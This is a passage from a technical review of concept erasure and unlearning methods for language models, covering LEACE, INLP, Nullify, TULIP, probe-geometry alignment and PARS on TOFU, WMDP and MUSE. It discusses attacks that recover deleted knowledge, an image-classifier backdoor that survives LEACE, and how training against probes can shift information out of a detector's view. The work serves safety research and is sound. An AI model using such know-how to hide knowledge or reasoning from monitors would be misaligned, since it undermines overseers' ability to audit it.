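The damage from removing 399 dimensions is likely to exceed 10%, because LEACE removes the directions along which questions about authors differ from one another, rather than random ones. The 3,600 questions about the other 180 authors ask about the same kinds of thing, such as birthplaces, parents and prizes.

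With only one hidden state per question, the edit also removes more than the answer. Each class mean is then just the class's single member xᵢ. The columns of C are proportional to xᵢ − μ, so PC = 0 implies Pxᵢ = Pμ for every question. All 400 questions end up with the same hidden state at that layer and token. No probe, linear or nonlinear, could decode the answers from it, because it no longer contains any information about which question the user asked.

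Using several rewordings of each question would make the classes more meaningful. LEACE would then remove the differences between the questions' average hidden states and keep the differences between rewordings of the same question. It would still erase the question along with the answer, because each question has only one answer, so the label cannot separate the two. Kaleem's data do not have this problem because many people share a city.

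Labelling questions by author is a compromise that takes 19 directions and aims to remove information about which of the 20 authors a question concerns. Two questions about the same author would still be distinguishable, and so would the 20 authors as a group from everyone else. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) also uses the 20 authors as its units when probing hidden states, but then trains the model to change those states.

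### How few examples weaken the guarantee

LEACE's guarantee covers only the sample behind the fit, and a few hundred examples represent the true class means badly in thousands of dimensions.

A rough calculation shows how large the estimation error can be. Suppose two classes have 200 hidden states each, scaled so that within a class every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. Each class mean is typically off by 1/√200, or about 0.07, in each coordinate, and the difference between the two means is off by about 0.1. Over 4,096 coordinates, the error vector has length about 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4.

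If the true class means are 2 units apart and each class follows a bell-shaped distribution, the best possible linear probe has an accuracy of 84%. The estimated difference in means is the true difference plus an error more than three times as long, so it points mostly in the wrong direction. Projecting it out removes about 9% of the squared distance between the true means, which leaves them 1.9 units apart, and the best linear probe still reaches 83% on new data. On the 400 hidden states used for fitting, the class means coincide exactly and every linear probe fails.

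A small evaluation can miss the problem. In this example, a difference-in-means probe fitted on another 400 hidden states is subject to the same errors and reaches only about 61%, which an evaluator could easily mistake for almost successful erasure.

More data solves the problem for some labels. Reducing the error from 6.4 to 0.2 takes about 410,000 independent hidden states. A collection of biology papers can supply far more hidden states than that, because every token produces one, although those of neighbouring tokens are not independent. The 400 questions in forget10 can't supply enough unless someone rewords them many times.

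Estimating the covariance matrix is a further difficulty, which the calculation avoided by choosing convenient units. A sample of 400 hidden states varies in at most 399 dimensions. LEACE fitted on these alone leaves the other 3,697 or more unchanged, and the hidden state for a new question may encode the answer there. Adding a large unlabelled sample to estimate the covariance helps, but it does not improve the estimates of the class means.

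New questions can also differ in form from those used to fit the eraser. *MPSelectTune* (Nag, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that representation erasure does not carry over directly to language models that receive their tasks as prompts, because a model's ability to give the label depends strongly on the prompt. The paper tests 12 prompt types, which vary in the number of worked examples (two to five) and how they are chosen. After a first round of fine-tuning to remove gender from the biographies, LLaMA2-7B's accuracy at identifying gender ranged from 49.6% to 72.1% across prompt types. A second round on the worst prompt type lowered the maximum to 62.7%. This experiment changed the model by training and measured its answers, so it does not directly test LEACE. But an eraser fitted on hidden states from one prompt type is not guaranteed to work on the other eleven.

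Nag and colleagues also used the answers to WMDP's biology questions as the concept to unlearn, and paired each question with an ordinary science question that the model should still answer correctly. They call this the hardest of their five tasks because the two kinds of question are so similar.

### Projecting at run time or in the weights

There are two ways to apply a linear eraser. One is at run time, when the program running the model intercepts the hidden state after a layer, applies Px + b and passes the result on, leaving the weights unchanged. The owner of a chatbot can run the model this way for every user, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without the extra step.

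The alternative is to build the projection into the weights. The small neural network in each layer produces its output as a sum Σ aᵢvᵢ, where the vectors vᵢ are fixed weights and the numbers aᵢ depend on the input. Projecting the output gives

P(Σ aᵢvᵢ) = Σ aᵢ(Pvᵢ),

so replacing every vᵢ with Pvᵢ once has the same effect as projecting the output each time. This covers only one component. A hidden state is a sum of the outputs of every component so far, including the embedding, which is the list of numbers the model first assigns to a token. To keep a direction out of the hidden state, the researcher must edit all the weights that write into it, and doing so also changes what the layers in between receive.

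The last layer is simpler, because the output layer computes V = WR + b from the final hidden state R. Replacing W with WP has the same effect on the scores as projecting R. But this only stops the output layer from using the information. The hidden states still contain it, so a probe on R would work exactly as before.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) edits weights because run-time steering does not persist when an attacker controls the model. Its method, PISCES, breaks each vector vᵢ into components with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express vectors as combinations of a few interpretable features. It then finds features whose most strongly promoted tokens relate to a concept, such as Harry Potter, and sets them to negative values in the vectors where they are strong. On Gemma 2, an open Google model with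 two billion weights, accuracy on questions about the erased concept fell to 14.3% of its original value, and accuracy on similar subjects fell to 84.1%. For RMU the figures were 21.8% and 77.2%. PISCES doesn't need a label for each hidden state, but someone has to decide which features belong to the concept, and the method has no theorem about probes.

PISCES also leaves the embeddings unchanged. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) argues that they hold part of the knowledge. It subtracts features of the concept from them directly, changing the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each concept.

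### Linear erasers in retrieval

A limited search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that applies INLP or LEACE to a language model's hidden states to remove the knowledge in WMDP or TOFU. Such work may exist, and the search terms did not include MUSE. The closest tests apply linear erasers to other kinds of models.

In *C²U in RAG*, Duan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives a language model the best matches along with the user's question. An encoder turns each question and document into a vector, and the program ranks documents by the dot product of the two vectors. They wanted to stop questions about a sensitive concept from retrieving documents about it. They left the document vectors unchanged and tried INLP and LEACE as baselines, fitting each on 400 labelled examples for vectors of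 384 to 1,024 dimensions.

One of the five collections was TOFU, where the concept to suppress was a sensitive biographical topic. Before any edit, 84.4% of the questions about that topic retrieved at least one document on it among the top five. LEACE lowered this share by 4.9 percentage points and INLP by 6.4, so about four in five questions still retrieved one. Averaged over all five collections, the share started at 94.7% and fell by 9.1 points with LEACE and 5.7 with INLP.

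About four fifths of LEACE's average reduction came from Amazon reviews, where the concept was the reviewer's sentiment. The reduction there was 36.6 points, compared with 1.0 to 4.9 on the other four collections. Sentiment resembles the attributes for which researchers first built linear erasers, whereas a scientific topic or a genre affects much more of a text. This may explain the difference, although the study did not test it.

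As a side effect, the erasers made questions on other subjects retrieve more documents about the target concept, with an average increase of 6.4 points for LEACE and 11.9 for INLP. This is probably because erasure makes the two kinds of question alike on average, which moves questions about the concept away from its documents and other questions towards them. On TOFU the increase was only 0.6 points for LEACE and 9.0 for INLP.

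Retrieval unsurprisingly survives the erasure. LEACE ensures that no linear probe can predict, on the fitted examples, whether a question concerns the concept. The search program instead compares the question with each document using every remaining coordinate, and a question about one particular author's illness still resembles the document that describes it. Duan and colleagues measured only what the program retrieved, not what a language model would answer.

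### LEACE against a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training so that inputs with a certain trigger produce an output the attacker chose. In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) used four kinds of trigger, such as a small patch in a corner of the picture, to plant backdoors in an image classifier. The label for whether an image has the trigger is exact, because every image exists with and without it. Yu fitted LEACE on these pairs, using the features just before the classifier's output layer.

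The model assigned the attacker's class to 99.5% of triggered images before LEACE and 99.2% after. Yu reports that LEACE removed the distinction between triggered and clean images as designed, but the backdoor continued to work.

Yu explains this with the scores of the output layer. Let m be the lead of the attacker's class over the best other class for a triggered image. A projection lowers the score of the attacker's class by some amount δₜ and raises the best other score by δₒ. The prediction changes only if

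m − (δₜ + δₒ) < 0.

If the attacker's class leads by 10 and the projection lowers its score by 6 and raises the competing class's score by 1, the attacker's class still wins by 3. Yu checked the condition with orthogonal projections that removed a single direction. Across 12 combinations of trigger and random seed, the average left-hand side of the condition correlated at −0.98 with the share of images whose prediction changed. The projection reduced the attack's success rate to 13.9% for the corner patch but left it at 68% to 94% for the other triggers.

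LEACE's objective may also be part of the explanation. It gives triggered and clean images the same mean, which lies between the two groups, so each group moves towards the other. Consistent with this, accuracy on clean images of the attacker's own class was 96.9% without an edit and 99.6% with LEACE. Whatever the cause, erasing whether an input carries a trigger did not erase what the model does with the trigger. The label "hazardous" is likewise distinct from the answers to hazardous questions.

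### Nullify: using the label instead of erasing it

*Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a closed-form linear method on TOFU and MUSE. Like INLP, the method is named after a null space, but INLP uses the null space to hide a label from a probe. Nullify finds directions in which the hidden states of retained prompts hardly vary and makes its edit depend only on those directions, so the edit barely affects retained prompts.

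Several recent methods also use the idea to protect retained knowledge, but they don't make hidden states linearly guarded. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) rewrites weights in closed form to map inputs from the forget set to an empty target, under the constraint that results for a sample of 100,000 Wikidata entries stay the same. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lower WMDP accuracy than RMU and slightly higher MMLU accuracy on two models.

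Nullify runs the model on each forget-set question twice, once followed by the memorised answer and once by a phrase such as "I don't know". The difference between the two average hidden states is a vector r, which points from abstaining towards answering. A matrix M should map h, the hidden state of the prompt's last token, to approximately r for forget-set questions and to zero for everything else. At ten of the model's layers, the method adds αMh to the hidden state of every token in the prompt, with α set to −2.

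To find M, Zhai and colleagues first project h onto the 75% of directions (3,072 of 4,096) in which retained prompts vary least. They then fit a penalised least-squares regression from the projected hidden states of the forget-set questions to r. Because the target r is the same for every question, the solution has the form M = rvᵀ for some list of weights v. The edit is therefore αr times the number v · h, which should be near 1 for questions to forget and near 0 for the rest. In effect, v is a linear probe for forget-set membership, so Nullify depends on the hidden states containing a label that LEACE would erase.

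On TOFU with 10% of the authors to forget, Nullify's forget quality was 0.58, compared with 0.29 for NPO and 0.45 for its simpler variant SimNPO. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares how the unlearned model and the retrained reference rate correct and incorrect answers, so 1 means that the test finds no difference. Nullify matched the reference's general usefulness score of 0.62. On the news part of MUSE, knowledge memorisation fell from 0.63 to 0.27 on the forget set (the reference had 0.33) and only from 0.54 to 0.51 on the retain set.

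Attempts to extract the answers had more mixed results. Across six kinds of adversarial prompt, the model revealed a correct answer 9.5% of the time on average, the same as the retrained reference. The averages match only because the model revealed answers more often than the reference for four kinds of prompt and much less often for the other two. When asked the TOFU questions plainly, it gave the answer 25.3% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the reference and 97.5% for the original model.

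An ablation (a test that removes one part of the method) suggests that some of the effect comes from pushing the hidden states in any direction. When Zhai and colleagues replaced r with a random vector of the same length, forget quality on the 5% forget set still reached 0.466, compared with 0.965 for r, and usefulness hardly changed. Without the projection that protects retained prompts, usefulness dropped to 0.36 even at the gentlest setting they tried.

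The knowledge stays in the model. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that Nullify suppresses access to memorised answers only while the edit is running, and they did not test it against attackers who can inspect or disable the edit. The lowest layer they edit is layer 8, so the hidden states below it are unchanged, and a probe there would recover the same information as before.

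## Training a model against probes

INLP and LEACE edit the hidden states of a trained model. Researchers can instead put a probe into the training loss, so that gradient descent changes the model's weights until the probe fails. The result depends heavily on whether the probe stays fixed or is updated as the model changes.

### Hiding an answer from the logit lens

The simplest probe, the logit lens, needs no training. It passes the hidden state of each intermediate layer through the model's own output layer, as if the model ended there, which gives every vocabulary token a probability at that layer. If a sentence should end in "Spain", that token often has the highest probability well before the last layer.

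Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, first used the lens as an attack. They deleted facts one at a time from GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, using ROME, a method that rewrites a weight matrix in a single layer. Each edit replaced the fact with the answer "dummy". As candidate answers, they then collected the most probable tokens at several intermediate layers, or the tokens whose probability rose or fell most from one layer to the next. An attack succeeded if the deleted answer was among a set number of candidates, since someone guessing a password can try more than once. The attacks recovered up to 38% of the deleted answers with 20 candidates and 18% with one. Sampling answers to rephrased questions, which needs no access to hidden states, recovered up to 29%.

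To defend against the lens, they added it to the editing objective. One version minimises

(1/|L|) Σ max(0, D_answer − D_k + m),

where the sum runs over a chosen set L of layers, D_answer is the answer's probability under the lens, D_k is the k-th highest probability and m is a margin. If the tenth most probable token has probability 0.02 and the margin is 0.01, a layer's loss reaches zero once the answer's probability is 0.01 or less. The other version maximises the entropy of the lens's distribution at each layer, which pushes all tokens towards equal probability.

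Patil and colleagues wanted to delete facts from the weights, and they considered earlier work on erasing information from hidden states irrelevant to that aim. Their training objectives, though, measure deletion through one particular lens. An answer can drop just below k-th place and still be found by an attacker with more guesses. More seriously, the output layer hardly responds to some directions of the hidden state, as a theorem by Reisizadeh and colleagues makes precise. Training can meet the objective by moving the answer into those directions, where a trained probe could still find it.

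### TULIP: a different layer for each token

Answers become visible at different layers. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. One copy had trained on all the TOFU authors, and the other only on the authors to retain. While the second copy processed a question about an author to be forgotten, the researchers replaced its hidden state at one layer with the first copy's hidden state for the same text.

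Without this transplant, the second copy predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, presumably because many of them follow from grammar or the question's wording. With a hidden state from a late enough layer, it predicted all of them. A single hidden state of 4,096 numbers carried the missing fact, and layers that had never been trained on the author could turn it into the right token. The layer at which the transplant started to work varied widely from token to token.

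TULIP therefore picks a layer for each token of each answer. It uses the logit lens to find the earliest layer from which the token stays in first place all the way to the end. At that layer it minimises

(h · w_t / (‖h‖ ‖w_t‖))²,

where h is the hidden state after the model's final normalisation step and w_t is the output layer's row of weights for the token. The loss is zero when h is perpendicular to w_t, so that the lens gives the token a score of zero. A second term keeps the hidden states of retain-set text close to the original model's at every layer.

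On TOFU with 10% of the authors to forget, TULIP reached a forget quality of 0.72 on the 8-billion-weight model. The best alternative, LUNAR, which steers hidden states towards refusals, reached 0.16, and NPO scored 0.00. TULIP also kept the model as useful as any other method did. On a model with three billion weights, however, TULIP scored 0.16 and LUNAR 0.37. In one published example, the 8-billion-weight model was asked for the name of a geology author born in Karachi after TULIP training, and it gave the same wrong name as the copy that had not been trained on her.

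On WMDP's biology questions, TULIP lowered accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0%, while RMU lowered it to 45.2%. MMLU accuracy fell by six points with TULIP and by almost eight with RMU. This comparison may understate RMU's effect, because Reisizadeh and colleagues report 31.2% accuracy for RMU on the same subject.

It is harder to judge whether the knowledge is gone, because the loss constrains only one direction per token and the others may still identify the answer. Kim and colleagues found that rephrasing the questions lowered forget quality only from 0.89 to 0.81 on the 5% forget set. They also stored the weights at lower precision, which can undo unlearning because rounding can erase small changes. Forget quality held up at 8 bits per weight but dropped to 0.30 at 4 bits. They suggest that TULIP's change is too localised to survive coarse rounding, which would be consistent with training having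 moved the knowledge only slightly.

A trained lens can decode more information than the plain logit lens. The tuned lens adds a small linear map at each layer, trained so that the lens's prediction matches the model's final one. FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* library provides code for it, and EleutherAI's public code for unlearning experiments also uses tuned lenses. Kim and colleagues found the plain lens better than the tuned lens at locating the layer where an answer takes shape. They conjecture that trained lenses predict the answer before the model has finished forming it. If so, trained lenses are better for finding leftover knowledge, and an objective that uses the plain lens will leave information in the model that a trained one would decode. However, a tuned lens that stays frozen during unlearning is still a fixed target.

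### Why the probe has to keep up

Training a model to raise a fixed probe's loss rewards reversing a feature more than removing it, even though a reversed feature is still decodable. Suppose one coordinate x of the hidden state is +1 for text about a forgotten author and −1 for other text, and a probe assigns the probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) to "forgotten". The probe gives the right class a probability of 0.88, for a cross-entropy loss of 0.13. If training moves both groups to 0, the probe assigns 0.5 to each class, and its loss rises to ln 2, or 0.69. If training instead swaps the two groups' values, the loss rises to 2.13.

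A model trained to raise a probe's loss can raise it more by swapping the two groups the probe separates than by merging them. Swapping destroys no information, so a new probe would separate the groups as easily as the old one did.

Refitting the probe after each change removes the incentive to swap the classes, because the refitted probe learns the opposite sign and its loss returns to 0.13 or less. A refitted probe can also give the same prediction for every input, so with two equally common classes its loss cannot exceed 0.69 on the data it is fitted to. The model can reach that maximum only if its activations contain nothing the probe can use to tell the classes apart.

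Ganin and Lempitsky made this contest practical to train in 2015 with gradient reversal. Each step updates the probe to lower its loss and the network beneath it to raise that loss, with the network's gradient scaled by a constant. Both updates use the gradient from one backward pass, so the method adds little computation. But the probe improves only slightly at each step and can lag behind the network. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg found that new classifiers could often recover an attribute after such training, which suggests that a probe may do poorly only because it is out of date. The same problem can arise outside unlearning, since training against any detector can make a model evade the detector without removing what it detects.

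Even a perfectly refitted probe detects information only in the layers, token positions and kinds of pattern the researcher has chosen, so training against it can shift the information to other places or forms instead of removing it.

### PRISM: a probe that resists small perturbations

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) introduces PRISM, which trains a probe to distinguish harmful from safe hidden states even when an adversary perturbs them. Unlearning then pushes the harmful states into the region that the probe classifies as safe. A second stage reduces conflicts between the forgetting and retaining gradients and looks for weights around which the loss changes slowly, so that later fine-tuning undoes less of the unlearning. The paper reports better results than earlier methods under several attacks on WMDP and MUSE.

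The perturbations should stop the model from evading the probe with a tiny shift across its decision boundary, but they don't prevent a large shift. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that PRISM aligns hidden states with a decision boundary without identifying the sensitive information in them. LEACE has a similar problem when it is used to erase a "hazardous" label, because questions about different pathogens remain easy to tell apart.

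### Probe-geometry alignment

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) target memorised text and refit their probe during training. Their main test model is Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million weights that can recite software licences and similar boilerplate from their opening words. They pair each memorised text with a control, a paraphrase in the same style that the model cannot recite. They train a linear probe to tell memorised texts from controls on all pairs but one, then test it on the remaining pair, so it has to pick up something that memorised texts have in common to succeed.

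Probe-geometry alignment (PGA) makes each text and its control look the same to that probe. At layer d, let ŵ_d be the probe's weights, scaled to length 1. The training loss is

λ_c · (loss on ordinary text) + (λ / (N|A|)) Σ_d Σ_i (ŵ_d · (h_d(text_i) − h_d(control_i)))²,

where N is the number of pairs, A is the set of layers and h_d is the hidden state of the last token. This loss doesn't reward a swap as a frozen classifier's loss would, because it is smallest when the two hidden states are level along ŵ_d. On Pythia-70M the probes cover all six layers, and the researchers refit them every 25 passes over the texts. Training lasts 200 passes, so the probes change about eight times.

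Penalising one direction per layer does little harm to the model's general ability. PGA lowered the average log-probability of the memorised tokens by 3.25, which makes each token about 26 times less likely, and the model kept 88.6% of its general ability as measured by its perplexity on other text. Teaching the model to answer "I don't know" lowered the log-probability by 1.05 and kept 79.4% of general ability. NPO lowered it by 18.99 but kept only 38.9%. When Rupa and Andy penalised the whole difference between the hidden states instead of its component along ŵ_d, the best setting suppressed 6.6 times less recall for each unit of general ability lost.

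The method harmed predictions on ordinary text more in Mistral-7B, a model about a hundred times larger. It made memorised tokens about 14 times less likely, but it also made tokens of ordinary text about half as likely.

### Below chance: erased or reversed?

After alignment, a newly fitted probe at Pythia-70M's last layer put every held-out text in the wrong class. A probe without any information would be right about half the time, so 0% accuracy doesn't show that the information was removed, although an auditor who looks only for low accuracy would call it a complete success.

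Rupa and Andy interpret the score as a reversed signal. Multiplying the probe's weights by −1 turns 0% accuracy into 100%. They recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. With this correction, the score at the last layer was 0.929 before alignment and 1.000 after. The same reversal appeared in a small model trained from scratch (a raw score of 0.189) and in GPT-2 Medium (0.061).

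Their warning is sound, since 0% accuracy does not prove erasure. It is less clear that an attacker could use the reversed signal, because testing on one held-out pair at a time can produce below-chance scores even when memorised texts do not differ consistently from their controls. For example, if there are three pairs, the memorised text might differ from its control by +2, −1 and −1 along some direction, which averages to zero. When the first pair is held out, the other two average −1, so a probe that compares averages expects memorised text to have lower values and misjudges the first pair. When either of the other pairs is held out, the remaining two average +0.5, so the probe expects higher values and is wrong again.

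Reversing the sign would score 100% on these three pairs but would not help with a fourth text. PGA creates roughly the conditions for this effect, because it pushes the differences towards zero over a small pool of texts. The effect could also explain the result on GPT-2 Medium, where the researchers did no training and only projected out two directions in which the groups' means or variances differed. The score at issue could therefore reflect a real reversed signal, an artefact of matching the averages, or both. Fixing the probe's sign on the pool and testing it on memorised texts from outside the pool would help separate these explanations.

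Small samples add to the uncertainty. With seven texts, a probe that guesses at random has an expected corrected accuracy of 0.656, because the correction replaces any accuracy below 0.5 with one minus that accuracy. Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels 200 times, and the best corrected accuracy over layers two to six reached 0.929 or more in about one shuffle in twenty. Across four training runs, the aligned model's corrected accuracy at the last layer averaged 0.893.

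Better evidence that information survived comes from probing beyond the last token, the only one PGA constrains. A new linear probe on the hidden states averaged over all tokens scored between 0.914 and 0.955 at layers three to five, and the best of eight kinds of classifier reached 0.979. When Rupa and Andy applied the penalty to these averages instead, the linear probe's score fell to between 0.548 and 0.568 at the same layers. But the strongest nonlinear classifier still scored 0.789 at layer three, and at the last layer the score was back at 0.929.

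On Mistral-7B, as on the other model, the probes failed mainly at the layers PGA had targeted. Corrected accuracy fell to between 0.500 and 0.714 at those five layers but was still 0.881 at the highest-scoring of the other layers.

### PARS: generative probes in the training loss

PGA's probe detects whether the model has memorised a text, which is different from recovering what the text contains. Reisizadeh and colleagues train against generative probes, which try to write the forget text out. Their method is called Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It minimises

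L_f(θ) + α · L_r(θ) − (β/|L_p|) · Σ L_ℓ(θ, φ*_ℓ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and the sum runs over a chosen set L_p of layers. L_f is the forget term, for which they use the NPO loss, and L_r is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the retain set. L_ℓ is the average cross-entropy of a probe that predicts each next token of the forget text from the hidden states at layer ℓ. φ*_ℓ is the best such probe for the current model, the one with the lowest loss. The minus sign means that the model improves its score when even the best probe does badly.

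The formula implies an alternation:

1. Hold the model fixed and train the probe at each chosen layer to predict the forget text.
2. Hold the probes fixed and update the model, so that it forgets by the NPO loss, keeps the retain set and raises the probes' loss.
3. Return to the first step, because the update has made the probes out of date.

The best probe depends on the model, so in principle the model's gradient should account for how the probe would respond to each change. By the chain rule,

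dL_ℓ/dθ = ∂L_ℓ/∂θ + (∂L_ℓ/∂φ)(dφ*_ℓ/dθ).

At the best probe, ∂L_ℓ/∂φ is zero because no small change to the probe lowers its loss. The second term therefore vanishes, and holding the probe fixed in step 2 gives the right gradient. If the probe has trained for only a few steps, the second term is not zero, and the model can lower its loss by moving information faster than the probe can follow. This makes the number of probe steps per model update one of the most important settings, but the paper does not state it.

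In the paper's audits of other methods, only the probes' errors on the answer tokens count, but the training loss covers every token of the forget text, including common words and grammar. PARS can therefore raise the probes' loss by damaging ordinary language prediction on that text as well as by removing facts. For the question about the stag party, the probe at layer 28 of the PARS model produced "2 Silicon Valley techies" instead of 2005, and the model itself answered 2012. The probe could no longer decode the year, but its output suggests a scrambled hidden state more than one that merely lacks the date.

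For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues used a model with about one billion weights and probed layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 of its 16 layers, numbered from 0. For the news part of MUSE, they used LLaMA2-7B and probed layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of 32. The loss does not directly discourage information at layers 0 to 23 of the larger model.

PARS needed two more hours of training than NPO on each benchmark. According to the paper's text, training time rose from one hour to three on TOFU and from two to four on MUSE, but the figures for the two benchmarks are swapped in its table. The runs used two high-end GPUs for TOFU and eight for MUSE, so the extra training took about 4 and 16 GPU-hours, respectively.

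Memory use rose by about 50% on TOFU and 15% on MUSE. The size of the probes may explain much of this difference. If each probe has the same form as the model's output layer, four probes would have about 1.05 billion parameters for the small model, nearly as many as the model itself, and about 0.52 billion for LLaMA2-7B, or 7% of the model.

### How well PARS worked

On TOFU, the main measure is an entailment score, the percentage of generated answers that a separate classifier classifies as entailing the correct one. A second score estimates how often the correct answer appears when the model randomly samples 64 answers. The relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. Values in every column except the last should be low.

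| TOFU, 10% of authors | Entailment | After relearning | Leak in 64 attempts | Entailment on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | – | 84.3 | 30.9 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 20.4 | 75.9 | 29.6 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 22.4 | 76.4 | 32.2 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 26.4 | 96.7 | 35.4 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 20.4 | 73.7 | 34.7 |

PARS leaked least before relearning and preserved performance on the retain set well, but after relearning it scored the same as NPO. PARS is NPO with the probe term added, so comparing the two is close to an ablation, and on this benchmark the probe term gave no extra protection against relearning. The original model's usual answers were right only about a quarter of the time, so the entailment score had little room to fall. Given 64 attempts, the PARS model still produced the correct answer in almost three cases out of four.

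PARS's score on a membership inference test is probably another warning sign. Reisizadeh and colleagues ran this test, which guesses from the probabilities of a text's tokens whether the model trained on it. The test measures how many standard deviations each token's log-probability lies from the average over the vocabulary, then averages the lowest 40% of these values. The original model scored −1.8, the other methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. The paper treats lower scores as better, but successful forgetting should make a model resemble one that never saw the text, and such a model is unlikely to score so low. The extreme score could even reveal which texts somebody had tried to remove.

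The MUSE comparison includes SAM, a version of NPO that trains the model to stay unlearned when its weights change slightly, so that relearning has less effect.

| MUSE, news | Verbatim | Verbatim after relearning | Knowledge | Knowledge after relearning | Leak in 64 attempts | Knowledge on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – | 96.4 | 55.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 90.9 | 41.8 |
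| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 83.3 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 80.6 | 41.7 |

Here the probe term seems to have helped. Verbatim recall after relearning was 26.8 with PARS and more than 41 with NPO and SAM. The improvement on the knowledge measure was smaller, about five points. Still, the PARS model regained almost half of the original model's verbatim recall in 75 steps. Part of that may be new learning, since the researchers fine-tuned on part of the forget set and then measured recall on the same set.

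Before relearning, PARS performed about as well as the other methods. It scored 40.1 for knowledge on the forget set, still above the 33 that Zhai and colleagues report for a reference model retrained without the articles. On the retain set, it scored 13 points below the original model, a loss that NPO and SAM shared.

The paper's summary gives a much more favourable picture than its tables. According to the summary, forgetting on TOFU is "perfect" by the entailment score, but the score in the table is 13.0. The summary also gives an 82.7% reduction in the leak in 64 attempts with PARS, but the drop in the table, from 84.3 to 73.7, is 12.6%. On MUSE after relearning, the summary puts verbatim recall 61% lower than with SAM and knowledge 19% lower, but the reductions in the tables are 35% and 10%. The tables are the safer guide because they contain the detailed results, and they show a modest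 advantage on one benchmark and a mixed result on the other. They give no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much a gap of a few points means.

All the columns in these tables measure the model's output. They do not test whether a different kind of probe, or one at a layer not used in training, could recover the forgotten text, and that test matters most for a method that trains against probes. Reisizadeh and colleagues probed other unlearned models on WMDP's biology questions but did not run PARS on WMDP. Their PARS results therefore cover only invented authors and news articles, where the forget set contains the text that the model should forget. The WMDP forget set only represents a field, so PARS would have to make knowledge unreadable that its probes were never trained on.

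## What the theorems guarantee and where they stop

An experiment covers only the probes that were trained, while a theorem can cover a whole family of probes. If the mean hidden state is the same for every class of the label, no linear probe can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. But this guarantee holds only for the label, layer and kind of loss specified in the theorem, and the rest of the model may still be able to use the knowledge easily.

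### A label that equal means do not hide

Suppose a hidden state has two independent coordinates, x1 and x2, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let the label be their product, x1·x2.

| Hidden state | Label x1·x2 | x1 + x2 | Absolute value of x1 + x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | −2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the label is already linearly guarded in these hidden states. LEACE leaves them all unchanged, even though the two coordinates together determine the label exactly.

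The next layer can make the label linearly readable. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose one unit computes max(0, x1 + x2) and another computes max(0, −x1 − x2). Their outputs add up to the absolute value of x1 + x2, which is 2 for one class and 0 for the other, so a linear probe on the two units predicts the label perfectly. Llama models use gated units, which multiply one weighted sum by s of another, where s(a) = a/(1 + e^(−a)) is a smooth version of ReLU. Two of these can compute the product x1·x2 directly, because s(x1)·x2 − s(−x1)·x2 = x1·x2.

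A trained model need not contain such units, but the theorem does not rule them out. Quadratic erasure, which also equalises the class covariances, would erase this label because x1 and x2 are perfectly correlated in one class and perfectly anticorrelated in the other. It would not erase a label defined by the product of three such coordinates.

A linear probe can beat chance accuracy even when linear guardedness holds. The rule "answer +1 if x1 + x2 − 1 is positive, otherwise −1" is linear, and it is right for three of the four hidden states. The theorem allows this because accuracy is not a convex loss. The rule's score is 1 unit on the correct side of zero for three hidden states and 3 units on the wrong side for (−1, −1). Counting the wrong side as negative, these distances add up to zero, so by convexity the rule's average loss is at least the loss of a score of zero, which is a coin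 flip. Training with cross-entropy therefore leads to a probe that ignores the hidden state, and an auditor who trains this way would miss the rule that is right 75% of the time.

### What a classifier's answers can reveal

Erasing a label at the last layer does not guarantee that the model's answers won't reveal it, though it seems safer because only the output layer remains and its scores are weighted sums. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) found a flaw in earlier papers' argument that such a layer could not recover an erased label. A linear probe can't recover the label from the scores, but turning scores into a choice between several answers is not a linear operation.

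Like Goel and colleagues, they measure information relative to a family of probes, as how far the family's best probe lowers the cross-entropy below that of the best constant guess. If the family contains every possible function, this is the ordinary mutual information, which further computation on the hidden state cannot increase. If the family is limited, further computation can increase the measured information. In the example, linear probes extract 0 bits about the label from (x1, x2) and 1 bit from the two ReLU units.

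Suppose someone trains a linear classifier for a different task on the erased hidden states and publishes only its answers. If the classifier has two possible answers, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that its answers reveal no more about the erased label than the hidden states did. Someone who sees an answer can only guess the label that goes with it, guess the opposite label, or ignore the answer. Each strategy amounts to a linear rule applied to the hidden state, so if one of them worked, the hidden states would not have guarded the label.

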